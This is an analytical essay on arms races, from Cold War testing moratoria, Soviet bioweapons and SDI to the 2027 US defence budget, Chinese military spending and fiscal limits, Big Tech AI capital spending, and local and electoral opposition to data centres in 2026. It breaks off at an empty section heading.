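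On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear tests. The first took place two days later, so preparations must have begun well before the announcement. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks. In October the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb ever exploded. The United States did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962, and that year became the busiest for testing in history. Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, so Khrushchev broke no formal promise. But many American officials concluded that an informal halt favours whichever side secretly prepares to end it. In 1963 the two countries and Britain banned tests everywhere except underground. The ban greatly reduced fallout, but the United States carried out about twice as many tests after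 the treaty as before it.

In November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. The Soviet Union joined a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme under a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when one of its directors defected in 1989, and Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992. Some Soviet officials seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too.

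In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cheating that stays hidden for that long should destroy restraint. It did not do so here because the United States had already decided that biological weapons were of little use to a country with nuclear ones, and would probably have given them up whatever the Soviet Union did. The Soviet programme killed people and created a danger that outlived the Cold War, but it didn't change the military balance. Secret cheating on that scale would have mattered far more with a technology that could change that balance.

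In a third case, restraint drew a better response. In August 1983 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing anti-satellite weapons. The US Air Force tested its own twice in 1984, and two weeks after the second test the Soviet government ordered a similar weapon, to be launched from a fighter aircraft. But in 1985, after one successful shot at a satellite, Congress banned further American tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union kept to its moratorium. The air force cancelled its weapon in 1988. The Soviet moratorium had given the American programme's domestic opponents an argument against it.

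Gorbachev made the largest gesture in December 1988, when he promised at the United Nations to cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men, about a tenth of the total, and to withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe within two years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* reports that he also planned to reduce military spending by 14.2 per cent. An invasion of Western Europe would have depended on those tanks, so in Kydd's terms an expansionist government would have been much less willing to withdraw them than one that wanted only security.

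The United States didn't reply at once. The new Bush administration spent the first months of 1989 reviewing its policy, because some of its members suspected that Gorbachev wanted only a breathing space. The United States hadn't reciprocated earlier either, when Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests for eighteen months from August 1985 and the Americans continued theirs. The doubters were persuaded this time after the Soviet Union let its allies' communist governments fall in 1989, and treaties on conventional forces and long-range missiles followed in 1990 and 1991. In September 1991 Bush announced that he was withdrawing most American short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later.

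### Did Star Wars bankrupt the Soviet Union?

In March 1983 Reagan called for a defence that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or "Star Wars", explored lasers and interceptors in space. In a popular account of the end of the Cold War, the Soviet Union ruined itself trying to match SDI, or saw that it could not and gave in. The Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* reports that Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, has long felt that the programme played some part in ending the Cold War. But Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* points out that much of the writing on the subject drew almost entirely on American sources.

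Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the Soviet response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry. The Soviet Union hardly responded for the first two years. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. But the defence industry saw an opportunity, and in July 1985 it won approval for two large programmes of missile defence and space weapons.

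Most of the projects in this nominal Soviet Star Wars program already existed, and the industry had put them under a new heading to protect their funding. One was a space laser begun in 1976. In May 1987 a giant new rocket launched a test version of the laser spacecraft, which had been stripped of most of its experiments for diplomatic reasons, but a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit. Work on the next spacecraft had stopped by September.

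Soviet planners found that countering an American missile shield would be cheaper than copying it. After Reagan and Gorbachev failed to agree on SDI at Reykjavik in October 1986, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat such a shield. The proposals included decoys, faster-burning engines, missiles that rotated so that a laser could not heat one spot, and weapons to attack the shield's satellites. One design gave a missile several separate second stages, so that soon after launch the defence would have as many as ten targets instead of one. Most of this used proven technology, and the leadership could hold it in reserve unless the United States deployed a shield. Podvig thinks having these options gave Soviet leaders the confidence to drop their objections to SDI and go ahead with arms reductions.

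He found no evidence that SDI, or the response to it, added substantially to the Soviet burden. Few of the Soviet projects were new, and those that got beyond research were among the cheapest. He also argues that SDI delayed disarmament, because Gorbachev withdrew large concessions at Reykjavik when Reagan would not limit the program. In his view, SDI also caused delay by strengthening the Soviet officials who favoured confrontation. One adviser's papers cannot show everything that Soviet leaders feared, but they are much better evidence about spending than American recollections.

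Total Soviet defence spending grew faster for three years after Gorbachev took office in 1985. Noren leaves open whether the American build-up was the reason. Even so, the increase was too small to bankrupt the country. If defence took 15 per cent of output and grew 3 percentage points a year faster than the economy for three years, its share would rise to only 16.4 per cent.

The long-standing burden of military spending is a more serious explanation for the Soviet collapse. Harrison describes a model in which the Soviet Union had to meet minimum needs for investment, consumption and deterrence. As American military spending rose, the Soviet economy could eventually no longer meet all three. But he thinks the timing is wrong, because the economy began to collapse in 1990 even though Gorbachev had relaxed the military requirement.

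Harrison also doubts that military spending must permanently slow growth. A government that takes the money from consumption makes its people poorer, but need not reduce the growth rate. In 1966 the CIA estimated that a 13 per cent cut in Soviet military spending would do little for growth and somewhat more for consumers. The CIA's *Many Burdens of Defense* suggests that a peace dividend might be smaller than expected because moving researchers and their equipment into civilian work would have required drastic administrative reform.

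Noren blames the Soviet collapse mainly on a failing system, badly designed reforms and bad luck, including low oil prices and the Chernobyl disaster. The defence burden still mattered, because Gorbachev's wish to reduce it gave him a reason to seek an end to the race. But a leader with different priorities might have carried it for years longer, as Gorbachev's predecessors had.

### The near misses

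Any arms-race stability that existed by the 1970s did not give the two sides reliable crisis stability. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and a senior officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The same day, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and both sides sent up fighters.

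Later alarms came from early-warning systems. In November 1979 a training exercise loaded into an American warning computer looked like a full-scale Soviet launch. In June 1980 a faulty chip produced another false warning. On 26 September 1983 sunlight reflecting off clouds caused a new Soviet satellite system to report five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war that November, when some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer was cover for a real attack.

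Better weapons had made such mistakes more dangerous. A bomber took hours to reach its target and its crew could turn back, but an intercontinental missile took about thirty minutes and nobody could recall it. Soviet leaders believed that the missiles the United States began to deploy in West Germany in late 1983 could arrive much sooner.

These episodes may also be evidence that the safeguards worked, since officers checked the warnings and leaders held back, but some of those checks depended on who was on duty. If five such alarms had each carried a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war, the two countries would still have had a 77 per cent chance of avoiding war in all five.

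## Defence budgets in the United States and China

Eisenhower thought Americans would make large sacrifices for defence for two or three years, but not indefinitely. In January 2026 President Trump said the military budget for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, should be $1.5 trillion instead of $1 trillion. By 3 December Congress had approved none of it, and defence officials were reportedly planning for something closer to $1.1 trillion, which would still be a record.

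### The $1.5 trillion request

When the White House published the full request in April, Fortune (2026) put the increase in defence spending at about 44 per cent and reported that Trump wanted to cut non-defence programmes by 10 per cent. The *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon, puts the increase at about 42 per cent.

About $1.15 trillion would come from annual appropriations, which in practice need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and therefore some Democratic support. The other $350 billion would come through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. Republicans used reconciliation in 2025 to provide roughly $150 billion for defence. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, lists the main items in the new reconciliation request.

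| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Defence factories, critical minerals and supply chains | $113.1 billion |
| Drone production | $53.6 billion |
| Government-owned AI infrastructure | $46 billion |
| Golden Dome, a planned missile shield for the United States | $17.1 billion |
| Space | $11.7 billion |

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said in October that about $50 billion of the reconciliation money was for autonomous and robotic systems, compared with $1.2 billion in the 2025 bill. The Pentagon lists $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems, including a pilotless refuelling aircraft.

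Figures for AI spending vary with what they cover. Hindustan Times' *Trump seeks $1.5 trillion defence budget for 2027* gives $58.5 billion for AI and battlefield command networks together. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes a single procurement line, which had received no money in the two previous years and depended entirely on budget reconciliation. American companies spend far more than any of these sums on data centres, without needing Congress to approve the spending.

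Huntington expected a race in quality to be fairly cheap because new weapons would replace old ones. But Trump's budget request would have paid for drones and AI in addition to more warships, including a new class of battleship.

### Annual money or one-time money

The House Appropriations Committee approved a defence bill of $1.072 trillion in June. In the accompanying report, its members called the reconciliation plan "risky and uncoordinated" (Breaking Defense, 2026). They objected to using a process with a different timetable and different committees in charge to pay for munitions and F-35 fighters, which the armed forces buy every year.

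The Senate Appropriations Committee made the same case at more length in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Companies build new factories when they expect steady orders, which a one-time payment does not guarantee. The administration had requested $43.4 billion in one-time money for multi-year munitions contracts, which the committee called "a contradiction in terms". Reconciliation money also reached contractors slowly. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 bill, the Pentagon had committed only half of the defence funds in it.

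Appropriators have a selfish reason to prefer annual funding, because they control it. But the White House soon supplied evidence for their argument. In November it asked for $5 billion for Golden Dome in the next temporary funding bill, saying that production begun with the 2025 reconciliation money could not otherwise continue (Rosenberg, 2026, *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding*).

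Hegseth argued for reconciliation on the grounds that a large one-time investment would leave room for new technology that personnel costs and expensive older systems usually crowd out. This makes some sense for a data centre's buildings and power lines, but less for its chips, which the government would have to replace every few years, or for its electricity and staff.

The Senate committee moved nearly $69 billion of the proposed one-time spending into its annual bill, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. But the bill's total of $1,072.7 billion is almost exactly what the administration requested for the same annual accounts, so the committee had to spend less on other items. It offered all service members a pay rise of 3.6 per cent instead of the 5 to 7 per cent the administration wanted, and it funded only part of the cost of several submarines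 and other ships, leaving later Congresses to pay the rest.

The Senate bill has $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, about 12% of the $53.6 billion in the reconciliation request, though the categories may not match exactly. It would give Golden Dome $9.4 billion, a little over half of what the administration wanted.

### What Congress was willing to pass

The reconciliation plan was in trouble well before the midterm elections. Defense Daily quoted Senator Mitch McConnell, a leading Republican appropriator, saying it was "safe to conclude" that there would be no third reconciliation bill. Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026) reports that Hegseth insisted on 14 October that the administration would pursue at least $350 billion whatever the election result.

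Two weeks later Politico reported that defence officials and congressional staff were working on a smaller plan. Politico's explanation, relayed by Rainey (2026) in *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request*, was that Senate Republican leaders had warned that they lacked the votes, and that some House Republicans were unhappy with the administration's foreign policy or reluctant to give the military more money.

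Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. By the end of November Congress had enacted none of its twelve annual spending bills, and temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December. *The Topline* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, put the gap between the parties' spending totals at hundreds of billions of dollars.

On 2 December Trump demanded the whole $1.5 trillion and said that it "cannot be cut!" The next day John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, took a procedural step towards a package combining temporary funding with the annual defence policy bill. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that senators were considering both money to replace munitions and limits on offensive operations against Iran. They quote Todd Harrison, a budget expert at the American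 Enterprise Institute, who saw "zero" chance that Congress would approve even the $1.15 trillion base.

A temporary bill would probably run until February or March. Such bills normally hold spending at the previous year's level and block new programmes, so the Pentagon's new AI infrastructure would have to wait unless Congress made an exception. The White House requested exceptions for 22 Pentagon programmes, including more than $21 billion for two submarine programmes.

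House Democrats calculate that the $1.072 trillion bill is $234 billion above the previous year's, an increase of about 28 per cent. The increase is only about 9 per cent if we count all of the $150 billion from 2025 towards the previous year's total. Congress is therefore willing to keep military spending at a record level, but not to raise it by half in a single year.

The request is also a poor measure of how much Americans would pay to compete with China, because much of the pressure for more spending came from the war with Iran. According to Defense Daily, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the war had cost $38 billion up to 1 August. It also estimated that the United States had lost between half and two thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025. Linda Bilmes, a budget specialist at Harvard, said that the $1.5 trillion figure had no "grounding in actual military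 need".

### How large a share of output

The Senate committee says that its bill amounts to 3.22 per cent of American output, well below the Cold War average. That figure implies an economy of about $33.3 trillion in fiscal 2027. The table compares the bill's share of output with other measures. Its other percentages are calculated from official figures for output, deficits and spending.

| Measure | Amount | Share of output |
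|---|---|---|
| Military spending, fiscal 2026, narrower measure | $917 billion | 2.9 per cent |
| Defence spending, fiscal 2026, Treasury measure | $965 billion | 3.0 per cent |
| Senate committee's bill, fiscal 2027 | $1,073 billion | 3.2 per cent |
| Request without reconciliation, fiscal 2027 | $1,150 billion | 3.5 per cent |
| Full request, fiscal 2027 | $1,500 billion | 4.5 per cent |

The first figure, from Infostart's *2 000 000 000 000 dollár* (2026), probably covers only the Defense Department's military activities. The second, which the news site Lebanon24 took from Treasury data, probably also includes the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons work. The Senate bill excludes nuclear weapons and military construction, which Congress funds in other bills.

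The table also mixes payments the government made in fiscal 2026 with sums it could commit in fiscal 2027. The government may take years to pay for a ship after ordering it, so a record budget can take several years to lead to record spending.

Even the full request would take a smaller share of national output than the 6.7 per cent spent on defence in 1986, so the American economy could support it. But public debt was about a quarter of national output when Reagan's build-up began, and it now equals a full year's output.

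### Interest and Ferguson's claim

IBTimes UK's *US Debt Surges 105% in a Decade to $40.2T* reports official figures for fiscal 2026. The federal deficit was about $2 trillion, or 6.2 per cent of output. Interest on the debt held by the public rose from $392 billion in fiscal 2021 to about $1.1 trillion.

Published figures for US government interest differ in what they include. Total interest was about $1.36 trillion, including what the government pays to its own trust funds. CBO puts interest on debt held by the public at $1.14 trillion, according to UA.News' *CBO estimates October US deficit at $409 billion*. Net interest, which also accounts for interest payments unrelated to Treasury securities, was about $1.05 trillion. All three exceed the $965 billion for defence.

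CBO expects the gap between interest payments and defence spending to widen. Its February 2026 projections, as summarised by the House Budget Committee (2026), show net interest rising from 3.3 per cent of output in 2026 to 4.6 per cent in 2036, when it would be almost double defence spending. More recent figures in Pringle (2026), *Over the next decade, the U.S. Treasury will spend $20 trillion*, put interest at $200 billion a month by 2036, or $2.4 trillion a year, against $2.1 trillion in the February projections. Part of the difference may arise because the two sources measure interest differently.

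The historian Niall Ferguson argued in 2025 that any great power that spends more on servicing its debt than on defence risks ceasing to be a great power. His examples include Habsburg Spain and eighteenth-century France. The United States now spends more on servicing its debt than on defence.

Other cases don't fit the rule. In the 1820s, Britain spent roughly twice as much on interest as on its army and navy, and it remained the leading naval power for the rest of the century. The United States also spent more on interest than on defence for much of the 1920s and early 1930s, shortly before it became the strongest military power in the world. The Soviet Union collapsed while it was spending heavily on its military and comparatively little on interest.

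The ratio can also improve while the country's finances get worse. If Congress kept defence at 4.5 per cent of output from 2027 to 2036 and borrowed all the extra money, defence spending would reach about $2.1 trillion in 2036, and interest about $2.4 trillion on the February projections. Interest would then be only slightly larger than defence spending instead of almost double, so the country would look healthier by Ferguson's test even though it would owe about $7 trillion more.

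Ferguson is right that interest competes with defence for money, but the deficit is a better guide to how much room is left in the budget. CBO's projections imply that output will grow by just under 4 per cent a year in dollar terms. With debt equal to a year's output, the government can run a deficit of nearly 4 per cent of output without the debt growing faster than the economy. The actual deficit was 6.2 per cent, so stopping the debt from rising relative to output would take tax increases or spending cuts of more than 2 per cent of output, or roughly $700 billion a year. If the government borrowed to raise defence spending from 3 to 4.5 per cent of output, the tax increases or spending cuts needed would be close to 4 per cent.

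Trump said in January that tariff revenue made the larger military budget affordable. A court then struck down most of the tariffs from his first year back in office. Infostart reports that the government had to refund $145 billion and net revenue from customs duties fell by 11 per cent to about $173 billion. Even before the ruling, tariff revenue would not have covered the extra $500 billion.

These projections cannot be used to predict when lenders might refuse to lend to the United States government on acceptable terms. The country borrows in its own currency, and investors worldwide hold its bonds. A gradual squeeze on the budget is easier to foresee than a sudden crisis. If net interest rises by the projected 1.3 per cent of output by 2036, the increase alone will equal more than 40 per cent of current defence spending.

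### China's budget and the $4 trillion claim

China's official defence budget for 2026 is about 1.91 trillion yuan (roughly $275 billion), about 7 per cent more than in 2025. Outside estimates are higher, but all are far below the figure in Trump's post of 2 December, which put China's military spending at more than $4 trillion, including subsidies.

| Source of the estimate | Year | Chinese military spending | How many times larger $4 trillion is |
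|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | 2026 | About $275 billion | 14 to 15 |
| SIPRI | 2025 | $336 billion | 12 |
| The Pentagon | 2024 | $330 billion to $450 billion | 9 to 12 |
| Mackenzie Eaglen, American Enterprise Institute | 2022 | $711 billion | Nearly 6 |

SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks military spending worldwide, adds items that China's official budget leaves out, such as paramilitary forces and some weapons research. Eaglen's much higher figure also adjusts for lower Chinese wages and prices. It is closer to what the same forces would cost in the United States, so it has the same weakness as the CIA's comparison of Soviet and American spending.

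*Trump Overstates China's Military Spending by Over 10x in Defense Push* (Crosscheck, 2026) found that Trump's figure of $4 trillion for China's military spending is 7 to 14 times higher than any credible estimate. The figure is also implausibly large relative to China's economy. It would be about a fifth of Chinese output, which is a little under $20 trillion, and roughly equal to the country's whole general public budget, which pays for schools, roads and most other services at every level of government.

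Subsidies can't account for the difference. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2025 that Chinese industrial policy cost the government around 4 per cent of output, or nearly $800 billion. Adding all of that, including support for solar panels and electric cars, to the Pentagon's highest estimate of Chinese defence spending gives about $1.25 trillion.

Exaggerating China's military budget could help to justify a real build-up, like the imaginary missile gap of 1960. If Congress believed that China spent $4 trillion on its military, it would conclude that the United States was far behind. But according to SIPRI, the United States spent $954 billion in 2025, almost three times as much as China.

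But the trend favours China. SIPRI found that Chinese spending rose by 7.4 per cent in real terms in 2025, while American spending fell by 7.5 per cent. If Chinese spending kept growing by 7 per cent a year and American spending by 2 per cent, China would match American spending in about 22 years. It could match American military strength sooner, because soldiers and ships cost it less and it can concentrate them in Asia.

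### How long China can keep paying

China's official defence budget has grown by about 7 per cent a year since 2022, faster than the economy. In 2025 Chinese output grew by about 5 per cent in real terms but only about 4 per cent in money terms, because prices were falling. The government also sets the defence budget in money terms, so the 4 per cent rate is the right one to compare it with.

Even if China's military spending grew faster than its economy, its share of output would rise slowly. SIPRI estimates that China spends about 1.7 per cent of its output on its military. If that spending grew by 7 per cent a year and output by 4 per cent, the share would reach about 2.3 per cent after ten years, well below the American share today. The Soviet Union spent around 15 per cent of its output on its military for decades, with a weaker economy.

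China's financial problems are mainly in its local governments, which provide most public services. They used to raise much of their money by selling land to property developers. That income fell from about 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to under 5 trillion in 2024, during a deep property slump. Many local governments had also borrowed through companies they own, whose debts the IMF has put at around 60 trillion yuan, close to half of national output.

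If those companies pay 4 per cent interest, their annual interest bill is about 2.4 trillion yuan, more than the official defence budget. China may therefore have crossed Ferguson's line too, depending on whether these debts count as the government's.

China's central government pays for the armed forces, so local debts don't directly reduce military funding. But in 2024 Beijing began letting local governments replace 10 trillion yuan of hidden debt with cheaper official bonds, and it will probably have to do more to help them. Defence already takes about two fifths of the central government's direct spending, which excludes transfers to the provinces.

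Ageing will later add to the pressure on China's budget. The country's population has been shrinking since 2022, and officials expect more than 400 million people to be over 60 by about 2035. Researchers at a Chinese state academy warned in 2019 that the main urban pension fund could run out by then. The government has since begun to raise the retirement age, but pensions and health care will still take a growing share of output. The IMF expects economic growth to fall below 4 per cent by the end of the decade. Raising military spending by 7 per cent a year would then leave a smaller share of output for other uses each year.

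### Whose finances bind first

The United States will probably face the harder choices first. Its interest bill is already larger than its defence budget. It has started the contest spending nearly twice as large a share of output on its military as China does, and raising that share requires votes from politicians who refuse to raise taxes or cut pensions. The Senate committee was already paying for ships in instalments so it could buy munitions.

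China can borrow more cheaply than the United States. Its ten-year government bonds pay less than 2 per cent, and its banks, mostly owned by the state, lend the savings of people who have few ways to move their money abroad. Its leaders can also cut civilian spending without facing an election, though they still worry about unrest.

However, this ranking is far from certain. On the IMF's broadest measure, which includes the local companies, China's annual deficit is more than 10 per cent of output and its public debt is over 120 per cent. By that standard, China's government is borrowing faster than America's. Its low interest rates also partly reflect a weak economy. A banking crisis could force Beijing to choose between rescuing cities and building ships before Washington faces a similar choice.

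The military figures are less of a problem for this comparison. Even if China's military spending were twice SIPRI's estimate, it would take only about 3.4 per cent of output, not far above the American share. The possibility of error matters because outsiders could be as wrong about China's spending as the CIA was about the Soviet Union's.

Neither the United States nor China is likely to run out of money for military AI. The $46 billion that the Pentagon wanted for AI infrastructure is about 0.14 per cent of American output, and a government short of money could save far more by delaying ships or cutting troops. In 2026, however, Congress put conventional weapons ahead of AI. Appropriators included munitions and fighters in the annual budget, while the administration had relied on a reconciliation bill to fund the AI infrastructure, and Republicans could not agree to pass it.

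## Private AI investment, public opinion and local opposition

The Pentagon is still waiting for the $46 billion it requested for AI infrastructure. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spend that much on buildings and equipment about every three weeks. Most of the American effort in AI therefore depends less on Congress than on investors, who have to believe the spending will pay off, and on towns and states, which have to let the companies build.

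Much of this spending would continue even if the rival state stood still, so it belongs mostly in the constant g of Richardson's equations, not in the reaction term. It also saves the armed forces money, because they can rent a model that somebody else paid to develop. But a government can't direct private investment the way it directs a naval shipyard. According to Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, Trump threatened on 20 November to put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centers abroad, saying that otherwise "China will take all of them". He had not yet told his officials about the plan.

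### What the companies spend

After their first-quarter results, the four companies planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how their plans changed over the year.

| Company | January plan ($ billion) | July plan | October plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
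| Microsoft | About 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| All four | About 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft made its cut in October because suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, not because it doubted the investment. Total spending is about 2.3 per cent of American output, compared with 3 per cent for defence. That total includes some construction abroad and some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

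Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. The $53 billion Alibaba programme that Roussel and colleagues mention covers three years, so Alibaba's yearly rate is about a twelfth of Amazon's. The Chinese state pays for a larger share of the total. Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach at most 700 billion yuan ($98 billion) that year, with up to 400 billion yuan from government and about 170 billion from the largest internet companies. The four American companies spent about $410 billion in 2025. China also has a state chip fund, set up in 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) to invest over several years. China publishes no figure for military AI spending, so there is nothing to compare with the Pentagon's $46 billion.

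### How they pay for it

Until recently the four American companies could easily cover their investment from earnings. According to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar!* (2026), a Turkish analysis of their accounts, their operations brought in $401.7 billion in the first nine months of 2025, and they invested $257.4 billion. In the same months of 2026 they brought in $498 billion and invested $496.7 billion. Alphabet and Meta, which had spent more than $66 billion buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025, bought back none in the same period of 2026.

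In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than they took in. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, puts their combined shortfall at about $45 billion, compared with a surplus of $36 billion a year earlier. The largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after reporting these results, and Alphabet accounted for more than half of the loss. Amazon's cloud business had grown by 39 per cent, but Google's managers admitted that AI answers did not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links.

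Borrowing fills part of the gap. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the four companies and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in nine months. It also cites Bank of America's forecast that the biggest data-centre companies could invest as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow would cover. Without borrowing, they would have to cut that investment by about 14 per cent. That would still be a third more than the four companies are spending now, although the bank's forecast may include more than those four.

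That calculation understates the risk, because some of the cash comes from AI developers that rent computing power with their own investors' money. If those investors lost confidence, the developers would rent less, which would reduce the big companies' cash flow and their ability to borrow.

### What a bust would do to each side

In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and the share prices of AI companies looked especially stretched. The same month Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist and former deputy head of the IMF, estimated that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would cost American households about $20 trillion. Neither said when a crash might come. A basket of American AI shares tracked by Goldman Sachs fell by 15 per cent in the October before the midterm elections, according to International Business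 Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*.

A bust would probably hurt unprofitable developers first, then the smaller companies that borrow to build data centres, and the four giants last. The US government might not bail them out. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) describes a resolution that progressive House members introduced on 29 October, declaring that AI companies should get no bailout if the bubble bursts, although nobody had proposed a bailout.

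Chinese spending would probably hold up better, because government supplies more of it and officials don't have to satisfy shareholders every quarter. But China's local governments are short of money, and its internet companies also depend on investors. Even if the four American companies halved their investment, they would still spend more than three times Bank of America's highest figure for all of China in 2025.

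The margin would not last through a long slump, because AI chips become outdated within a few years. The fibre-optic cable that telecoms companies laid before the crash of 2000, by contrast, carried traffic for decades. A bust would slow the technology but might not calm the rivalry. In Harris and Vickers's model, both sides try harder as the gap between them narrows, so a slump that hurt the leader more could encourage the Chinese government to spend.

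### Electricity, land and water

Even well-funded companies need land for data centers. Levy (2026), in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections*, reports that the search for it has taken developers deep into the countryside, where conservative ranchers have joined forces with environmental groups. In New Mexico, an environmental group is challenging drilling permits for wells that would supply Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex for Oracle and OpenAI. Farmers and ranchers there worry about their water rights during a drought.

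A finished data centre brings a town fewer jobs than its price suggests. Oracle's representatives promised 1,000 long-term jobs at its campus in Abilene, Texas. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase Project* (Kern, 2026) compares this with a Texas Tribune estimate that running the site will take about 100 people. Abilene expects about $30 million a year in revenue, and its sales-tax receipts rose by a third, but rents went up by nearly half.

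New demand from data centres can lower electricity bills where the grid has spare capacity and raise them sharply where it doesn't. The independent market monitor for PJM, which runs the grid in a region from New Jersey to Illinois, attributed $9.3 billion of extra costs for 2025–26 to data centres. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where electricity use grew between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises, because more customers shared the fixed costs of the grid.

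### What Texas paused

Texas has had two separate pauses, and newspapers have often confused them. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* sets out what each one covered.

| | Grid pause | Permit pause |
|---|---|---|
| **Began** | 3 August 2026 | 21 September 2026 |
| **What stopped** | The first group study of large power users, and approvals to switch on data centres and crypto mines of 75 megawatts or more | Environmental permits for data centres |
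| **Status at the end of November** | No public sign that it had ended | Ended on 16 November |

Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" a year earlier, began the grid pause by ordering an audit of the projects waiting to connect. There were more than 1,800, totalling 474 gigawatts, about five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. Many exist only on paper. In September the grid operator, ERCOT, sorted the applications, putting 204 projects totalling 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluding 373 totalling 302.2 gigawatts. Its audit reports are due by 10 December.

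The pauses did not stop every project. According to Kern, within days of Abbott's September order the state's environmental agency mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant to supply data centres, although Abbott's spokesman said the agency had approved no permits. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the state issued other permits through an automatic system until it shut the system down. The first permit after the pause seems to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. Projects already under way also continued. Oracle had received six of the eight buildings in Abilene by September, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that the last two started up around 1 November.

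Abbott lost the governorship in November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who takes office on 19 January. Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026) reports that she has promised to block all new data-center approvals until the legislature passes rules on water, electricity and tax breaks. But she doesn't think she can stop projects already approved, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. A bill backed by a majority of state senators would set rules on cooling, water and tax breaks from September 2027.

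### AI in the midterms

More than 500 American towns and counties had banned or paused data centres before the midterm elections, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). In November, voters in 13 states passed 40 of the 41 further restrictions on their ballots. KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that 44 of 45 passed. Eleven municipalities in Ohio adopted outright bans.

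The effect of data centres on races for Congress is harder to judge. In an NBC exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called them crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. But people who have just heard a list of issues often agree that each one matters. When pollsters asked voters about their main concerns, the economy, corruption and the state of democracy came first. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the top issue, and the AP Voter Poll, as KSL reports, found that the issue did not especially motivate people.

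Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) points out that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records in favour of rapid AI development. That proves little without knowing how many of the winners had similar records. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) offers better evidence from an original August survey of 1,000 adults. People who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. Still, some opponents may have turned against data centres because Trump praised them.

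The industry's money did not buy much protection. HR NEWS reports that the two largest AI campaign groups, one favoring light regulation and the other stricter rules, put $50.7 million into the primaries and then largely withdrew. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the main exception to this withdrawal, in which an industry group spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

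### What Americans say about pace and China

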